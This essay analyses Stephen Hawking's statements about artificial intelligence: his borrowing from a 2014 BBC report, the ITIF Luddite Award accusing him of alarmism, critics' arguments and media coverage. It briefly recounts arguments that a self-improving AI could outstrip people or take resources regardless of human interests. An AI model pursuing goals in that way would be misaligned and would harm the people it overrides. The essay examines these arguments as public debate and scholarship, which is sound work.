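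He supported banning particular uses of AI, and in July 2015 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". He still expected work on AI's capabilities to continue. His line in the Beijing speech that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment" sounds like a call for a general pause, but the same sentence asks researchers to focus "not only on making AI more capable, but on maximizing its societal benefit". The Chinese translation published alongside the speech is stronger, suggesting that research should pause briefly and shift its focus from capability to social benefit.

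Hawking also thought the research had to start early. He said on Reddit that it might take decades to work out how to make AI beneficial, and that it was better to begin now than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". In *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* he contrasts AI with fire. People made repeated mistakes with fire and then invented the fire extinguisher, but with powerful AI the first attempt "may be the only chance we will get".

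### Optimism and doubt

In Beijing, Hawking said he was "at heart an optimist" and that the potential benefits of creating intelligence were huge. Earlier in the speech, he had said that others believe that people can control the pace of technology for a long time and that AI's potential to solve many of the world's problems will be realised, but that he was "not so sure."

These statements don't contradict each other, since one is about how large the benefits could be and the other is about whether people will get them. The hopeful view Hawking doubted closely follows a remark by one person, Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, whom the BBC had quoted in 2014 as a less pessimistic voice. Several other sentences in the speech match the same BBC report.

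| BBC report, December 2014 | Hawking in Beijing, April 2017 |
| --- | --- |
| Carpenter: "we will remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time" | Other people think "humans can command the rate of technology for a decently long time" |
| Carpenter: "infinitely helped by it, or ignored by it and sidelined, or conceivably destroyed" | "infinitely helped by AI, or ignored by it and side-lined, or conceivably destroyed" |
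| The reporter, on Hawking: "he fears the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans" | "I fear the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans" |
| The reporter, on jobs: clever machines "will swiftly destroy millions of jobs" | Clever machines will "swiftly destroy millions of jobs" |

Whoever prepared Hawking's Beijing speech almost certainly worked from the BBC report, and even turned the reporter's paraphrase of him back into the first person. According to Tsjeng (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, he had told the BBC that the primitive forms of AI "we already have" were very useful. In Beijing he used the reporter's wording, "developed so far".

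Hawking doubted one of Carpenter's remarks and adopted the other as his own, without naming Carpenter either time. "Infinitely helped" is the strongest phrase about benefits in any of Hawking's statements, and it came from Carpenter, who was betting that AI would be a positive force. When a conference in Sydney screened the Beijing speech, Computerworld used the phrase in its headline and credited it to Hawking. The idea that AI might ignore people also came from Carpenter. Hawking repeated the whole sentence in Lisbon, so he presumably agreed with it, but repeating it is weak evidence that he had thought much about outcomes between the best and the worst.

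Hawking was more hopeful in Lisbon. He said "I am an optimist" and "we can create AI for the world", and that it could work in harmony with people. Ingham quotes the speech at length, including the optimism but not "I am not so sure". Hawking said people "simply need to be aware of the dangers", identify them, manage them well and prepare in advance. The word "simply" is surprising because he had said about six months earlier that the existing tools for controlling AI were inadequate.

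Hawking had not become steadily more confident. Only a week before the Lisbon speech, as Detrick noted, he had told Wired, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether".

The book keeps Hawking's doubt but leaves out most of his optimism. He is still "not so sure" that AI's potential will be realised, although he mentions being well known as an optimist about the human race. The passage no longer includes the phrase "at heart an optimist", which he had used in Beijing, or the sentence about being infinitely helped. Other people completed the book after he died, so they may have made these cuts simply to shorten a repetitive text.

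## Whether Hawking was one-sidedly alarmist

Alarmism means exaggerating a danger, or stressing it so heavily that the benefits are overlooked. Critics of Hawking, and of warnings like his, complained that he left out the benefits, that he gave the dangers too much weight, and that a physicist was in no position to judge. The first complaint can be settled from his own texts, but the second is harder to settle because it depends partly on how likely the dangers are.

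### The Luddite Award

The most public accusation of alarmism came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that gives an annual Luddite Award, a mock honour for holding back technology. ITIF (2015) published ten nominees on 21 December and invited the public to vote online. Two of the entries named Hawking. One, which also named Musk, was for "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and the other was for supporters of a ban on "killer robots".

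The alarmists won in January 2016 with only 27 per cent of the vote. Bolton (2016) wrote in the Independent article *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* that neither man was directly named as a nominee, but ITIF named both in its December list.

ITIF argued that alarmism distracts from AI's "enormous benefits" and that panic could delay those benefits by discouraging investment. Its president, Robert Atkinson, accused Hawking and Musk of "demonizing AI in the popular imagination". But when he asked whether either man was personally a Luddite, he answered, "No, of course not." He also told the news site CNET, in a remark quoted in ITIF (2016), that it is "not inappropriate" to call for safe and responsible development, but that "the problem is their tone scares people".

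If the complaint is that Hawking left out the benefits, it is wrong. Twenty months before the nominations, he and his co-authors published the hope that AI might end disease and poverty, and 11 months before, he signed the open letter that repeated it. Atkinson's complaint about tone is harder to dismiss, though his example, a remark about "summoning the demon", was Musk's. Hawking's closest equivalent was his December 2014 statement to the BBC that full AI could end the human race. That was frightening, and the only benefit he mentioned alongside it was the usefulness of primitive AI.

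The feared loss of investment did not happen. Nine months after the award, Hawking told his Cambridge audience that "enormous levels of investment" were going into AI, and AI in the life sciences alone later attracted tens of billions of dollars. Investment might have been even higher without the warnings, but fear of AI also attracted money. IBTimes UK reported that Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a $1 billion non-profit to help build "safe AI".

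Andrew Maynard, who studies responsible innovation at Arizona State University, replied to the nominations within two days. His article first appeared in The Conversation as "If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in!" and was reposted as *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite* (Maynard, 2015). In the reposted version, he agrees with ITIF that innovation drives growth but says ITIF overlooks the need to innovate responsibly. He cites the European Environment Agency's case histories of asbestos and of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in which people came to harm because others ignored or missed early warnings. He mostly defends Musk and mentions Hawking once.

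The asbestos comparison shows that some early warnings are right, but not whether this one is. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a February 2016 blog post that defends Hawking by name, concedes that some alarms, such as those about vaccines, are baseless. But it argues that the honest response to an exaggerated worry is to point out its errors, and that ITIF wrongly treats all innovation as good. The post also compares ITIF's award with the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used from 1975 to 1988 to ridicule government spending, often on research. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, thought those awards made people afraid to take the risks that discovery requires. On that view, ITIF was using a tactic that discourages innovation.

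Both replies defend the right to give warnings. Neither makes the simpler point that Hawking had already named the benefits.

Maynard returned to the episode in The Conversation in 2023 and pointed out that the original Luddites were skilled users of textile machinery who objected to wealthy industrialists using new machines to take away their living. In that sense the label suits Hawking better than ITIF intended. Two months before the nominations, a questioner on Reddit had brought up the Luddites, and Hawking replied with his warning about machine-owners keeping the wealth.

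### The balance between hopes and warnings

In the University of Cambridge's transcript of his 2016 speech there, Hawking gives almost equal space to the benefits of AI (63 words) and its dangers (65 words). These counts leave out two neutral sentences, which say that AI will transform every aspect of life and could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation. He explains neither the benefits nor the dangers. He lists autonomous weapons, oppression, economic disruption and a machine with a will of its own as briefly as he mentions ending disease and poverty.

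Hawking gives the dangers more space elsewhere. The 2014 article is mostly about risk, although he and his co-authors end by asking what people can do to improve "the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks". His Reddit answers of October 2015, which Tegmark reprinted, are even more lopsided. In six answers about AI, he never mentions the hope of ending disease or poverty or of repairing the natural world, and the only concrete benefit he names is a life of leisure.

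He also explains the dangers in more detail than the benefits. On Reddit he describes how an AI that became better than people at designing AI could improve itself repeatedly without human help, until its intelligence exceeded ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails". He never explained in similar detail how AI would cure a disease or end poverty. The closest he came was the passage in his last book about implants for people with spinal-cord injuries.

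There are innocent reasons for this. Most of the Reddit questions were about dangers, and how a machine without malice could hurt people needs more explanation than why curing diseases would be good. Even so, someone who read only those answers would learn almost nothing about what AI might be good for, so the complaint that he gave too much weight to dangers is partly fair for this text, as it is for the BBC interview.

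Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar complaint in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, though about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* rather than Hawking. He wrote that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignore benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author from 2014, quoted this argument in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* and called it "nonsense". They compared it to complaining that engineers who study meltdowns at nuclear power stations are forgetting about cheap electricity.

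The analogy works well for specialists, whose job is to study one thing, but less well for Hawking, because he was speaking to a general audience that might hear little else about AI. However, he usually did mention AI's potential benefits.

Etzioni's main argument was about timing. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he had one question sent to 193 fellows of the main American association for AI research, asking when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied:

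| Answer | Share of replies |
| --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated the survey answer "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had not asked about a threat, and that Russell had given that answer himself and was still worried. Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers did ask, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity on balance, or catastrophic. Three-quarters of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by his logic, people could ignore the worst risks of climate change because they are also decades away. Etzioni replied that they still differed on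 many details, but he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

These surveys measure opinion, and a majority of experts can be wrong. But Hawking's position was compatible with Etzioni's results. On Reddit, he was asked whether he was warning about current systems or urging people to prepare early for the distant future. He said "the latter" and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know when human-level AI would come. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), prompted partly by Hawking's comments, similarly reports that leading AI scientists strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs this century but thought the date very hard to predict.

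Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. He and Hawking disagreed mainly about when to start work. Hawking wanted to start at once, and the control problem was still unsolved ten years later, which supports his position.

### Whether a physicist could judge

*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), a guide for policymakers by the American law professor Ryan Calo, names Hawking among famous people who "apparently" believe that AI is civilisation's greatest threat. For this, Calo cites a news story about Bill Gates rather than anything Hawking wrote. He then reports that "some say" such claims come almost entirely from people who "lack work experience in the field", and lists Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. An earlier draft, quoted in Slashdot's *Why AI Won't Take Over The Earth* in August 2017, was harsher, describing the three as having "no formal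 training in the field" without the "some say".

Calo concedes in a footnote that Russell is one of a "handful of AI experts" who share the worry. The concession is significant in Hawking's case because Hawking took much of what he later said about AI from the 2014 article that Russell co-wrote.

Like ITIF, Calo worries that talk of an apocalypse is a distraction. ITIF thought it would draw attention away from AI's benefits, while Calo thinks it could draw policymakers' attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Calo's criticism applies less to Hawking than to someone who spoke only of superintelligence, since Hawking also warned about weapons, inequality and lost jobs.

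Calo questions the danger itself, too. He doubts that an AI could be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. Hawking's anthill example is a fair reply, because the engineer who floods the ants is intelligent but has a goal in which ants don't count. Calo also cites Yann LeCun's quip that computers have no testosterone, meaning that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. But the argument Hawking took from Omohundro doesn't depend on such a wish, only on a goal that more resources would help achieve.

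Other parts of Calo's case have aged badly. He wrote that nothing in AI research showed how to fully model even a lower mammal's intelligence, and that mainstream researchers thought machines able to form an intent to harm were hundreds of years away. General-purpose models now do skilled work in many fields. The warnings also no longer come mainly from outsiders. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, three of the best-known researchers in the field. Their signatures make it hard to attribute Hawking's worry to a physicist's ignorance of AI, though they don't prove he was right about the danger.

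In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology at Edinburgh, examines how warnings from "prestigious" people outside AI shaped the view of it as a threat to human existence between 2014 and 2018. Galanos compiled a chronology of these warnings in the press and traced their influence on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the commentators "expanding experts" and describes their knowledge of AI as "questionable". The paper finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debates and recommends involving more AI experts in policymaking. *Monstrous AI as an Existential Threat* (Galanos, 2022) restates the finding with Hawking and Musk as the examples.

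A chronology can show that officials took up a theme after celebrities raised it, but not what the officials would have done otherwise. The reported absence of AI experts is also hard to reconcile with the fact that Russell co-wrote the 2014 article and AI researchers signed the 2015 letter. The finding is still plausible as an account of the press. The Independent's headline for the article that Hawking wrote with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek named only Hawking.

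Two other critics who name Hawking say the reasoning behind such warnings is weak. Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, a post on a University of Notre Dame blog, complains that people who call AI an existential risk rarely spell out the argument. Hawking spelled it out on Reddit, though only in a few sentences. Mind Matters, whose publisher promotes "human exceptionalism", faults Hawking and others for not seriously considering the claim that people cannot, by definition, design an intelligence greater than their own. Hawking had answered a similar question on Reddit, noting that humans evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. Neither example involves design, so they don't fully answer the objection. But the claim behind the objection is also unproven, since people routinely build machines that outperform them at particular tasks.

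Lack of expertise is a poor argument for calling Hawking one-sided. If he knew too little about AI for readers to trust his warnings of extinction, they should also discount his hopes for the end of disease.

### The headlines and Hawking's reply

Editors could make Hawking's 2017 Lisbon speech sound hopeful or frightening. VOA ran the Reuters report under a headline that began with ending poverty and added a call for caution, while Fortune's headline on Detrick's article gave equal prominence to ending poverty and "kill us all". The National's headline used "worst event in the history of our civilisation". IBTimes UK opened its story with the same warning but then quoted the whole passage on benefits and Hawking's remark that he was an optimist.

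Coverage of the 2016 Cambridge speech varied even more, although the speech's hopes and warnings are almost equal in length. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns of dangerous AI* introduced a short video in which he says AI will be either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. ShortList's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen* kept only the "worst" half in its headline and told readers to "run for the hills". The article quotes most of the benefits but omits the sentence about disease and poverty. TechRadar's *AI could bring the best of times, the worst of times* kept both halves.

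Silicon UK, by contrast, quoted the benefits in full and left out the list of dangers. Its reporter thought Hawking "seems to have mellowed", which is probably a mistake. Hawking had already called the benefits "huge" in 2014, and a year after the Cambridge speech he told Wired that AI might replace humans altogether. A reporter who knew him only from the BBC interview would naturally have heard the Cambridge speech as a change of heart. Ingham's report on the Lisbon speech, which quotes both the hopes and the warnings at length, gives a more accurate picture of him.

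Hawking himself blamed the press. When a teacher of AI complained on Reddit that journalists presented his view as a belief in "evil AI", he replied, "You're right: media often misrepresent what is actually said." CNNMoney's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* reported that he felt misrepresented. His complaint was fair, but it corrected only the idea that he expected machines to hate people. He did not say that reporters had ignored his hopes for AI or exaggerated his view of the danger. He also gave the BBC his most frightening line himself, when asked about the software that helped him type.
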